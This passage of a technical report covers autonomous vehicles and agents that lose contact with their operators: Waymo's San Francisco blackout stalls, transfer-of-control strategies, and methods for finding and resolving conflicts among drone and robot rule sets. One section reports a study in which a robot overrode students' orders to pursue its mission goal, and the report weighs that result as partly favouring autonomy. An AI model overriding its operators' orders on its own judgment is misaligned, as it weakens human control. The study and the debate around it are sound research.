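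According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmations out of caution during its early deployment. They had worked during smaller outages, but this time they led to a "concentrated spike" in requests and then a backlog.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave the following timeline:

- **From noon:** Some signals were dark, but the cars had no notable difficulty with them.
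- **About 5 p.m.:** Requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number, and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited.
- **About 5.55 p.m.:** Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot. It had begun returning cars at about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The total counts stops, and one car could stop several times, but SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026)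 both describe more than 1,500 stalled cars.

The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the four-way-stop rule itself usually worked. The weak point was the duty to confirm. A company can staff for that when a few signals fail, but less easily when a third of a city loses power. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly thought the cars' software had not failed and called the event an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025).

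The link may also have contributed. A Waymo spokesperson, quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, said that the outage had delayed some confirmations by affecting local connectivity. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have been another cause. He had seen this problem elsewhere in the industry, and it can make delays far longer than a staff shortage alone would. Some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so an assistant who answered requests in order of arrival might release a car that was still blocked.

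*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. It lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a Waymo car blocked its way. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation lost time moving another Waymo car, and a third blocked a fire crew on its way to a different fire. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

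Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because the suspension did not clear the cars already on the streets.

SFMTA acknowledges that the city's records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. The records probably also miss some incidents, since staff were busy with the emergency. They show that emergency crews moved cars at least four times, whereas Waymo knew of two.

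### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main change was to the rule, so that staff can now mark a region as being without power and the cars there expect dark signals. In effect, the company gives one permission for the whole area. Product director Chinmay Jain says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at those signals.

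Waymo also added a system that alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. SFCTA reports that the company trained its hotline staff further and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. These changes address the overload, but a car that loses its link before staff mark the region will not receive the permission. It would need its own rule, perhaps one that lets it skip confirmation after several dark signals in a row.

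Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, according to KQED. At the invented rates above, a fleet of that size would keep ten operators busy on an ordinary day and 200 during a fault that affected every vehicle. Waymo's real request rates could be quite different, and the company declined to give city supervisors several details about its capacity. In its filing, the SFMTA asks the state to require companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and to test those plans with local agencies.

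### Later cases in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, 2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) describes minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway. According to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026), some passengers waited for hours, and videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stopped taxis.

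EVMagz reports that Apollo Go's customer service blamed network problems, but Baidu had not confirmed this. If it is correct, the cars responded to a lost link by stopping wherever they were. China later suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

Waymo had further trouble on 4 July 2026, when more than 30 of its cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours (KQED, 2026). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they have no script for as the company expands to 15 US cities. This weakens the case for adding a special rule after each incident, because the next event that makes many cars ask for help may have nothing to do with traffic signals.

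### Planning who decides, and for how long

A vehicle whose only rule is to ask the operator has no instruction to follow if the operator doesn't answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) proposed planning for silence in advance with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of who may decide and for how long. In the paper's notation, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides.

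They developed the idea after trouble with their own office assistants. Each member of their research group had a software agent, called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and volunteered its user to give talks. In the first version, Friday learned from examples when to ask its user, and then waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. This helped, but there were still some dramatic failures:

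- One agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to decide.
- A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

How well a time limit works therefore depends on what the system does when time runs out. Friday often had too little information about its user's plans to make good decisions, and waiting five minutes did not change that.

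Scerri and colleagues instead compare strategies by their expected value. A decision is worth its quality minus the cost of the time spent waiting for it. For a strategy that asks the user and returns the decision to the agent at time T, the calculation is:

```
value = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × (Q_user(t) − W(t)) dt  +  N(T) × (Q_agent(T) − W(T))

P(t)              how likely the user is to answer at time t
Q_user, Q_agent   quality of the user's and the agent's decision
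W(t)              cost of having waited until time t
N(T)              probability that the user has not answered by time T
```

Suppose a drone on a medical flight asks its operator where to land. The operator's choice scores 100 points and the drone's own choice scores 70, because the operator is better at recognising unsuitable places. There is a 60% chance that the answer comes after one minute, a 10% chance that it comes after two, and a 30% chance that it never comes. Waiting one minute subtracts 5 points and waiting two subtracts 30, because the battery drains and the patient's need grows. If the drone waits until its battery is empty, the result scores −100.

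| Strategy | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 70 | 70 |
| Ask, and decide after one minute without an answer | 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 65 | 83 |
| Ask, and decide after two minutes without an answer | 0.6 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 + 0.3 × 40 | 76 |
| Ask, and wait indefinitely | 0.6 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 + 0.3 × (−100) | 34 |

Waiting for one minute is best here, but the best choice depends on how busy the operator is. If a long queue cuts the chance of an answer in the first minute to 10%, asking and waiting a minute is worth 68, and the drone does better by deciding at once. A company could send its vehicles the current waiting time so that they stop asking when answers are unlikely to arrive in time.

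The agent should take the decision back when the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the user's better judgement. A time limit is therefore not always useful. If each further minute does the same harm and the chance of an answer stays constant, the case for giving up is no stronger after an hour than after a minute. A limit is useful when conditions get worse during the wait, as when a drone's battery drains or traffic builds up behind a car.

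A strategy can also include an action that gives the user more time to answer. Friday could postpone a meeting by 15 minutes while it waited for its user. A car could pull into a parking space before asking for help, since waiting there is much less disruptive than waiting in the middle of a junction. Such actions have their own drawbacks, as with the meeting that was moved almost 50 times, so the agent has to plan the whole sequence instead of choosing one step at a time.

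The research group used agents that chose strategies this way for more than six months and judged their decisions sensible. However, a badly timed meeting is a minor mistake, and the scores are much harder to set when a wrong decision can injure someone. The users also wanted guarantees, so the researchers added constraints that let a user forbid or require particular actions. An operator who wants rules to stay fixed during a flight can do the calculation beforehand and write only the result into the rule set, such as "ask, wait one minute, then land at the approved place".

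### A robot that stops waiting for orders

People may not accept a machine that acts without an answer. Schermerhorn and Scheutz's *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* begins with a robot that has a plan for saving its mission but cannot reach its team leader for permission. Their experiment tested a milder case, in which the leader was available but busy.

Ten students with no experience of robotics each led a simulated robot on an imaginary planet. Each student had to find boxes in a room and solve the multiplication problems inside them. Solving these stood for measuring rocks. Meanwhile, the robot had to find a place with a good signal and transmit the results within four minutes. Each student completed three runs with a robot that acted only on orders and three with one that could act on its own. The researchers varied which robot came first.

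The autonomous robot gave each goal a priority by multiplying its importance by its urgency. The urgency of obeying orders stayed constant, while the urgency of finding a signal and transmitting rose as time ran out. If the student had not dealt with these tasks, the robot started looking for a signal after 150 seconds and began the transmission after 195. It announced what it was doing and gave a reason when it refused an order.

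| Average per student | Autonomous robot | Robot that waited for orders |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions, out of three | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Commands the student gave | 54.4 | 79.9 |
| Problems completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Problems correct | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Rating for helpfulness, from 1 to 9 | 7.3 | 3.4 |

The difference in transmissions is large and statistically significant, but the difference in correct answers is not quite significant, so it only weakly suggests that the students could concentrate better. Nine of the ten students gave the autonomous robot at least one order that it refused, yet on average they rated it no more disobedient than the other robot.

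These results favour letting a vehicle act after a deadline, provided it explains itself, but they come from an easy case in which the robot knew the mission's goal, its departures from orders served that goal, and its mistakes could not hurt anyone. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned to test a robot whose independent decisions harmed the mission, and suspected people might tolerate disobedience less from a robot in the same room. A student who watches a robot rescue a failing run may also judge it more kindly than a pedestrian would judge a drone that lands nearby without permission.

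### Stopping, returning or proceeding

Once a vehicle stops waiting, it has three basic options. Their risks depend on the kind of vehicle and where it is:

| Fallback | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Safe in a parking space, dangerous in a junction or on an expressway | Hovering drains the battery, and landing depends on what is below |
| Return | The way to the depot may have the same obstacles | The base has a known landing place, but the drone needs enough energy and a lawful route |
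| Proceed | Reasonable if the car can do the next step alone, such as crossing a dark junction as a four-way stop | Reasonable if the destination is close and the operator has already approved a place to land |

Stopping is usually the easiest option for a car, because it can wait without using much energy. But the San Francisco and Wuhan cases show that "stop" is too vague for a rule. Smith has argued for a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition that would exclude pausing in a live lane. In his view, if a system pauses there to wait for help in a way a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4. An operator could require the car to leave the junction first and then look for a parking space, at least while its sensors and brakes still work.

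A drone cannot wait for long, so an operator has to decide before take-off what it will do if the link fails. If it returns to base, as R3 requires, staff know where it is going even when they can't contact it. But suppose it loses its link when it has enough energy for 12 minutes of flight and is three minutes from the clinic and 15 minutes from the base. Under R3 it turns back, its battery runs low on the way, and R1 makes it land wherever it is. Continuing to the clinic would be safer if the landing place there is clear.

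The operator could limit R3 to flights with enough energy to get home, and name another landing place for the rest. Brief interruptions of the link need to be handled separately. If a drone loses its link behind a hill and the airspace above is open, it might climb for a few seconds to restore the link before abandoning the flight.

A fallback that suits one vehicle can also fail when a fleet uses it all at once. If a network fault sends 40 drones home to a base that can receive one a minute, the last waits about 40 minutes in the air. The operator could give each drone a different landing place or arrival time. Waymo faced a similar problem on the ground and returned its cars to their depots in waves.

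For R5, the operator could combine a time limit with a landing place that somebody has approved before take-off:

```
R5   Context:     emergency_medical_flight
     Ask for:     landing place, if the link is working
     Meanwhile:   continue towards the clinic
     Wait:        at most 60 seconds
     Then:        land at the place approved before take-off
```

In this version, the drone uses a default answer when nobody replies, and it doesn't ask when the link is down. This creates a new problem, because R3 still requires a drone without a link to return to base.

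## Finding contradictions before the vehicle moves

Fixing one problem in a rule set can create a contradiction elsewhere. Revising R5, for example, made it contradict R3. An operator can often find such a contradiction before the vehicle moves, because it follows from the wording of the rules and a description of the circumstances.

### Direct, indirect and situated conflicts

In *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, Myers and Morley (2002) returned to their simulated disaster-relief vehicles to study what happens when a supervisor's rules recommend inconsistent responses. They distinguished direct, indirect and situated conflicts.

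In a direct conflict, rules contradict each other at the moment the agent chooses a plan. One rule may require a plan that another forbids, as with R1 and R2 when the battery is low and there are people below. Two rules may each require a different plan when the agent can carry out only one, as with R1 and R3 when the battery is low and the link is lost. Two rules may also specify the same plan but differ on a detail, for example if one names the clinic's roof as the landing place and the other names its car park. Direct conflicts are easy to detect because the incompatible instructions apply at the same time.

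In an indirect conflict, the agent can begin to follow every rule, but the plans later interfere, perhaps because they need the same resource. The drone can have a similar problem when it obeys only one rule. If it turns back under R3 with too little energy for the flight, the battery runs low on the way, and R1 and R3 then conflict. Myers and Morley consider interference between plans generally difficult to detect in advance, and their methods do not cover it.

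A situated conflict is a clash between a rule and the current state of the world. In Myers and Morley's example, the supervisor has told the agents to adopt any medical emergency that affects more than five people. One occurs while every truck and helicopter is busy. Each agent has three plans for a new task: start it at once, postpone it or ignore it. The software uses the supervisor's rule to filter out the plan to ignore the emergency. According to Myers and Morley, the other two plans need a free vehicle, so no plan is left and nobody responds.

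The printed plans differ slightly from this account, because the plan to postpone a task is meant for a busy vehicle. The emergency would then wait in a queue, a milder failure but still a bad one for six injured people. In either version, comparing the rules with each other would not reveal the problem, because only one rule is involved.

### Why rules that only require asking do not clash

Myers and Morley state that conflicts "cannot arise" among the rules that adjust an agent's autonomy, which are permission and consultation requirements. They expect conflicts only among strategy preferences, which recommend how to do a job. But Mercier and colleagues name conflicting rules as one of the main drawbacks of norm-based autonomy.

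There is a good argument for Myers and Morley's claim, though they do not give one. A permission requirement forbids an action until somebody approves it, so an agent can always comply by not acting. Suppose one rule requires approval for landing away from base and another for landing after dark. A drone then needs both approvals to land in a field at night, and if the operator refuses either one, it does not land there. A third such rule would add questions and waiting, but no contradiction. Prohibitions do not contradict each other either, since a vehicle that does nothing breaks none of them.

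An obligation changes this, because a vehicle that does nothing breaks it.

| Rules that apply together | Can they conflict? |
|---|---|
| Two prohibitions | No, if the vehicle can safely do nothing |
| Two permission requirements | No, if the vehicle can safely wait for both approvals |
| A permission and a prohibition for the same action | The vehicle can comply by refraining, but the author has to decide which rule holds |
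| An obligation and a prohibition | Yes, if the vehicle cannot do what is required without doing what is forbidden |
| An obligation and a permission requirement | Yes, if approval does not arrive before the vehicle has to act |
| Two obligations | Yes, if the vehicle cannot do both |

Myers and Morley are therefore right about rules that only make an agent ask, but Mercier and colleagues are right about rule sets in general, because a set that covers emergencies nearly always contains obligations.

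The argument depends on the vehicle being able to wait, and a drone in the air cannot wait long. If every landing place needs an approval that never comes, the drone will eventually come down without approval, even though no two rules contradict each other. Compatible rules can also lead to conflicting instructions. If one rule requires the drone to ask the hospital where to land and another requires it to ask the flight supervisor, the hospital and the supervisor may name different places. Myers and Morley's system avoids this by having a single supervisor.

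An operator can reduce conflicts by using prohibitions and duties to ask wherever the vehicle can safely wait, and obligations only where it cannot.

### The conflicts among R1 to R5

The original five drone rules conflict under three pairs of conditions. Some situations meet more than one pair, so the last column counts each situation only in the first row it matches.

| Conditions | Conflict | Situations | Newly counted |
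|---|---|---|---|
| Battery low, people below | R1 requires landing on the spot and R2 forbids it | 8 | 8 |
| Battery low, link lost | R1 requires landing on the spot and R3 requires returning to base | 8 | 4 |
| Link lost, every way out crosses a restricted zone | R3 requires returning to base and R4 forbids the only routes | 8 | 4 |

In total, the rules conflict in 16 of the 32 situations. Fewer than half of all flights should run into a conflict, because low batteries and lost links are rare. A lost link can lead to a low battery, so the two are not independent.

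All 16 conflicts involve R1 or R3, the only obligations in the set. R5 conflicts with neither of them, because they already determine where the drone must land and leave it no landing place to choose. If the operator deleted both obligations, the conflicts would disappear, but no rule would then make a drone with a failing battery land.

The revised R5 raises the total to 20. It tells the drone to continue towards the clinic and then land at the approved place, so it now imposes its own obligations. It conflicts with R3 on medical flights without a link and with R1 on medical flights with a low battery, and each conflict adds two situations. It could also conflict with R4 if the clinic lies beyond a restricted zone. The operator revised R5 to deal with unanswered questions and had no reason to think about batteries, so it makes sense to repeat the conflict check after every edit.

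### Looking for overlapping conditions

Five rules make only ten pairs, which a person can compare by hand. For larger sets, Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments*, give a method that software can apply to any prohibition and any obligation:

1. The software checks whether both rules can refer to the same agent, in the same role, doing the same thing. It looks for values that make the two descriptions identical, a procedure called unification. For example, "no drone may land at place X" and "drone 7 must land at place Y" match if the drone is drone 7 and X and Y are the same place.
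2. It combines the limits that the two rules set on those values, and tests whether any value satisfies them all.
3. It checks whether the periods in which the two rules are active overlap.

The rules conflict if they pass all three tests. The method treats a permission and a prohibition the same way. For example, if one rule permits flight above 50 metres and another forbids flight below 100 metres, the rules overlap between 50 and 100 metres.

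Kollingbaum and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to place a sensor on a grid. An obligation covers columns 10 to 50 and rows 5 to 45, and a prohibition covers columns 5 to 60 and rows 15 to 40. The two overlap in columns 10 to 50 and rows 15 to 40.

This overlap is a real contradiction if the obligation applies to every value in its range, as Kollingbaum and colleagues assume, because the agent then cannot avoid the overlap. If the obligation only requires the sensor to go somewhere in the area, the agent could put it in row 10 and obey both rules. An operator should therefore treat an overlap between an obligation and a prohibition as a warning and check what the obligation requires.

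### Comparing classes of action

KAoS, the policy system that can block an agent's actions, compares classes. Bradshaw and colleagues describe the steps:

1. KAoS sorts the policies by precedence.
2. It compares each policy with those below it in the list.
3. It checks whether the two policies are of opposing types. An action may be both permitted and forbidden, both required and forbidden, or both required and exempt from the requirement.
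4. If the types are opposed, a theorem prover tests whether the two classes of action could have a member in common.

The fourth step finds conflicts between rules that use different words. In Bradshaw and colleagues' military example, the fictitious country of Arabello forbids members of its headquarters from communicating with outsiders. A later policy allows its intelligence agent to send coalition partners reports about enemy submarines. The prover can find the conflict because the intelligence agent belongs to the headquarters, the partners are outsiders, and sending a report is a form of communication. Similarly, a ban on landing on "transport land" would conflict with a duty to land in the nearest car park if someone had classified car parks as transport land.

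KAoS could check a new policy and resolve its conflicts in a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer of the time. Adding the policy to the prover's database usually took about ten times as long.

Both methods would find the conflict between R1 and R2, because one requires a landing that the other forbids. Neither would find the other two conflicts in the drone set without more information. R1 and R3 are both obligations, and neither method compares two obligations. R3 and R4 name different actions, returning to base and entering a zone, and their wording doesn't show that one involves the other. These two conflicts account for half of the 16 situations.

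The operator can expose the clash between R1 and R3 by writing down what R1 rules out. If R1 also forbids the drone to fly anywhere else once its battery is low, the software will detect that this prohibition clashes with R3. To expose the clash between R3 and R4, the operator has to add the fact that if every way out crosses the zone, the drone must cross it to return to base. Kollingbaum and colleagues treat conflicts that arise from relationships between actions as a separate problem.

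### Rules with deadlines

Some conflicts depend on timing. Researchers in Britain and Canada have studied them using a language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules. A SLEEC rule requires the machine to respond to an event, usually within a time limit, unless an exception applies. The language is close enough to English for lawyers and ethicists to use.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives two rules for a robot that helps people at home. If a smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call for help within two minutes. If the user falls, it must call for help within four minutes, unless the user does not agree, in which case it must not call during those four minutes.

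If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later, the robot must call by the third minute but must not call before the fourth. If the alarm sounds three minutes after the fall, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call in time. The two rules clash only if the alarm sounds within about two minutes of the fall. A person reading them could easily miss this, since one rule is about fire and the other is about consent.

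An established tool for SLEEC rules translates the rules into a formal language in which time passes in steps. A program called FDR then searches for sequences of events after which the robot cannot obey two rules at once. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) adds a language model to help people interpret and correct the problems FDR reports.

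Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute. This removes the contradiction, because the ban always ends before the deadline for reporting a fire. But if the alarm sounds just after the fall, the robot still has to wait nearly a minute before it calls. An exception for fires would be safer, but a conflict check would accept either version, because it tests only whether the robot can obey both rules.

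Translation can introduce errors of its own, especially with exceptions to exceptions. One SLEEC rule tells a robot to open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, but to open them after all if the user is highly distressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) warns that earlier translations, which treated "unless" as a logical "or", introduce inconsistencies when there are several exceptions. A checker could then report a fault that is in the translation and not in the rule. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) avoids this by splitting the rule into separate cases:

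```
request, dressed                       → open the curtains
request, undressed, not distressed     → keep them closed and say why
request, undressed, highly distressed  → open the curtains
```

Exactly one case applies to each request, so the exceptions cannot contradict each other. An operator could write R1 the same way, with separate cases for land, water near a shore and open water.

### Conflicts among three or more rules

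A computer can quickly compare all 4,950 pairs in a set of 100 rules, but this misses any conflict among three rules in which no two conflict on their own.

Suppose the operator replaces R1 with a more flexible rule that requires a drone with a low battery to land within five minutes, in any location. The drone is above a festival, with people everywhere below it, and is surrounded by restricted zones. It can reach empty fields beyond the zones in time.

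| Rules the drone tries to obey | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Land within five minutes; do not land above people | Cross a zone and land in a field |
| Land within five minutes; do not enter a zone | Land in the crowd |
| Do not land above people; do not enter a zone | Stay in the air |
| All three | Nothing |

The drone can always satisfy any two of the rules by breaking the third, so checking the rules in pairs finds no conflict. The conflict shows up only when all three are checked together. The original R1 conflicts with R2 wherever there are people below, so the flexible rule is still better, but its remaining conflicts are harder to find.

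A program could also test every group of three, but 100 rules make 161,700 such groups and almost four million groups of four. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, describe a method that tests each rule against the whole set at once. Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, works as follows:

1. It rewrites every exception as an ordinary condition. "Open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed" becomes "if there is a request and the user is not undressed, open the curtains".
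2. It translates each rule into a logical formula about events and the times at which they happen.
3. It adds a statement that the event that triggers a particular rule does happen.
4. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, looks for any course of events that satisfies all the formulas together.
5. If none exists, the tool uses the solver's proof to identify the rules and the particular clauses responsible.

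If step 4 fails, nothing can trigger the rule without breaking some rule. Feng and colleagues call this a vacuous conflict. For example, one rule might require opening the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, while another forbids opening them for 40 minutes after any request.

Most conflicts arise only in particular circumstances, and the tool needs a different search to find these situational conflicts. It looks for a course of events in which the robot has broken no rule so far but has just become subject to a requirement that other rules prevent it from meeting. The tool treats each requirement as a period of time in which the robot has to act, and there is a conflict if prohibitions cover the whole period.

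For example, one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support. Another forbids opening them for 30 minutes after the user makes a certain request. If the request comes five minutes after the call, the ban ends after 35 minutes and the robot still has five minutes to comply. If it comes ten minutes or more after the call and the curtains are still closed, the ban covers all the remaining time. The robot could have avoided this conflict by opening the curtains right after the call, so a conflict can depend on how promptly a machine acts.

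### What checks of 233 rules found

Feng and colleagues tested the tool on nine case studies, including care robots, a hospital triage system and automated driving. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and several engineers, wrote 233 rules in small teams. Each team reviewed its rules by hand and agreed on them before the tool checked them.

The tool found no vacuous conflicts but 20 situational ones, each involving two or three rules. The three case studies closest to vehicles and drones contained 15 of them:

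| Case study | Rules | Situational conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a driver attentive while sharing control with an automated car | 28 | 8 |
| Making an automated car give priority to emergency vehicles | 19 | 4 |
| Protecting forests by detecting and treating tree diseases | 15 | 3 |
| The other six case studies together | 171 | 5 |

These case studies are too few to show that vehicle rules conflict more often than others, but they do show that a team can miss conflicts in a set of only 15 rules. The conflicts were easy to miss because each depended on particular values of two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions that the rules used. The tool took less than a minute per case study on a laptop.

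LEGOS-SLEEC also looks for redundant rules, rules so strict that the system cannot do its job, and harmful behaviour that the rules fail to prevent. The published totals for all these problems differ. Feng and colleagues' detailed results add up to 68 genuine problems, but their summary gives 62. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, give 40 for what appears to be the same set of rules. Feng and colleagues' text and detailed results both give 20 situational conflicts. They also wrote the case studies themselves, although they kept the rule writers separate from the tool's developers.

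Correcting the problems made the rule sets longer. About 60% of the corrections added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% deleted one and 7% merged rules. In the case study about emergency vehicles, the team added 20 rules to a set of 19. Most of the problems in that set were missing rules rather than conflicts, so correcting only the conflicts would probably have required fewer additions. Still, an operator who checks a rule set thoroughly should expect it to grow, and each new rule can create conflicts.

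People also have to understand a conflict before they can correct it. The first version of the tool listed the value of every condition at every moment, including many irrelevant ones. Kolyakov and colleagues changed it to show only the conditions that appear in the conflicting rules, which removed more than 80% of the values. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each resolved one conflict with the old version and one with the new. All four were faster with the new version, and their average time fell by about 43%. However, only four people took part, and automatic completion of rules was added at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from clearer explanations.

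LEGOS-SLEEC can also find conflicts that arise when a rule changes during a task. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that is tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors when a new consent profile takes effect and no longer allows this. Continuing would violate the new consent, and stopping would prevent the system from monitoring the patient, so the controller gets stuck. The tool could find this conflict in advance because the researchers had included the change of consent among the events. A drone operator could likewise include an airspace closure during a flight.

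### What these checks miss

A check that finds no conflicts may still have missed some. Feng and colleagues designed their search for situational conflicts to report only real ones, but it leaves out a class they call transitive conflicts, in which no single required response is blocked. The case of the drone that turns back with too little energy is also hard to find in advance, because the checker would need to represent distance, wind and battery use as well as the rules.

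Missing facts can cause false alarms too. A checker will report a conflict between R1 and R3 whenever the battery is low and the link is lost, but if the drone is already above its base, landing there satisfies both rules. R3 and R4 also do not conflict if the base lies inside the ring of restricted zones. The operator can add such facts to the check, but an error in them may hide a real conflict. If the operator wrongly records that the drone always has enough energy to get home, the checker will skip the cases in which it does not.

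Checking rules for contradictions can also miss competition for limited resources, which Bradshaw and colleagues left to future work. Two drones with identical, consistent rules can both need the only free landing pad. Whether they do depends on the day's flights, so an operator would have to check the schedule as well as the rules.

Checks on the rules also cannot show whether the machine will follow them in time. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design for the home robot in which engineers mistakenly made it finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, so the robot calls for help after the four-minute limit, even though the user has agreed to the call. The rules do not conflict, and the researchers found the fault only by checking a model of the robot's design against them.

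## Deciding which rule gives way

A conflict check shows an operator where the rules contradict each other, but the operator still has to decide what the vehicle should do in those cases. Rewriting a rule removes some conflicts. Others remain because both rules are sensible but the vehicle cannot always obey both.

Take the drone above the festival again, hemmed in by people and restricted zones, but under the original R1. Its battery is low, its link works, the flight is not a medical one, and it can still reach an empty field beyond the zones. It has three options:

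- Landing on the spot breaks R2, the rule against landing above people.
- Hovering breaks R1, the rule to land when the battery is low.
- Flying out to the field breaks R1 and also R4, the rule against entering restricted zones.

Almost any operator would want the drone to fly to the field. Most of the usual ways of resolving conflicts choose something else.

### Fixed precedence

The simplest methods settle every conflict by a principle chosen in advance. Myers and Morley mention a policy language by Lupu and Sloman (1999) that used several such principles, including setting explicit priorities, preferring negative rules over positive ones, and preferring specific rules over general ones.

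Putting prohibitions first is cautious and easy to apply, but it cancels any permission meant as an exception. In the KAoS example, the intelligence agent could not send its submarine reports, because the ban on communicating with outsiders would always apply. Above the festival, R2 and R4 would both take precedence over R1, and the drone would hover until its battery ran out.

Putting specific rules first handles exceptions, because an exception normally applies in fewer situations than the rule it modifies. *Argumentation-based Security for Social Good* (2017) describes a tool that finds conflicting rules and gives priority to the more specific one. But this works only when one rule's conditions include the other's. R1 depends on the battery and R2 on the people below, so neither is more specific. The principle can also give a bad answer. R3 counts as more specific than R4 because R3 applies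 only when the link is lost and R4 applies everywhere, so a drone without a link would fly home through a restricted zone.

Designers can rank the responses instead of the rules. A drone's list, from mildest to most severe, might be continue, hover, return to base, land, and stop the motors. When several rules require different responses, the drone carries out the most severe one. With a low battery and a lost link, it would land, because landing is more severe than returning. Each new rule needs only a response from the list, so the method stays simple as the rule set grows. But the list can't include a prohibition such as R2, because a prohibition is not a response, so the festival drone would land in the crowd.

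The remaining method is to rank the rules. *On resolving conflicts between arguments* (2022) points out that n rules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and somebody may need to state a preference for each pair. A ranked list settles all of them at once, including pairs the operator never thought about. For example, an operator who ranks R2 above R4 with crowds in mind has also decided that a drone should enter an airport's airspace to avoid landing above one person in a field.

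### Adding up weights

Myers and Morley give each of the supervisor's preferences a weight and score every plan:

```
score = sum of the weights of the rules the plan satisfies
        − sum of the weights of the rules it violates
```

The agent prefers the plan with the highest score. Suppose plan A satisfies two rules of weight 3 and violates one of weight 5, while plan B does the opposite. A scores 3 + 3 − 5 = +1 and B scores 5 − 3 − 3 = −1, so the agent chooses A because the two lesser rules together outweigh the greater one. Under a strict order with the weight-5 rule at the top, the agent would choose B no matter how many lower rules B violated.

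Outvoting is reasonable for the preferences in Myers and Morley's disaster-relief system, such as when to use helicopters. It is dangerous for R2, because enough minor rules could together justify landing on people. An operator can prevent this by giving each rule more weight than all the rules below it combined, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If each rule is either kept or broken, these weights reproduce a strict priority order. Inserting a new rule near the top requires raising every weight above it.

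Weights become harder to choose when rules can be broken to different degrees. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, list the usual complaints that weights depend heavily on the scenario, that people misinterpret them, and that they often require a common scale for unlike things. For example, somebody has to decide how many metres inside a restricted zone are as bad as one minute's delay.

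A weighted sum also cannot select some compromises at all. Suppose a drone has three routes home, and the operator scores each from 0 to 10 for noise over houses and for time spent above a busy road:

| Route | Noise over houses | Time above the road |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 10 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 |
| South | 10 | 0 |

With equal weights the totals are 10, 12 and 10, so the middle route isn't chosen. Changing the weights doesn't help, because one of the outer routes always has a lower total. Ranking one rule strictly above the other can't select the middle route either.

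### Rulebooks

A car that must break a speed limit should break it by as little as possible. A ranking of rules cannot express this if each rule counts only as kept or broken, because one second at 46 km/h and ten minutes at 90 km/h are then the same violation. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) combines a ranking with measures of how badly an outcome breaks each rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the method at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv.

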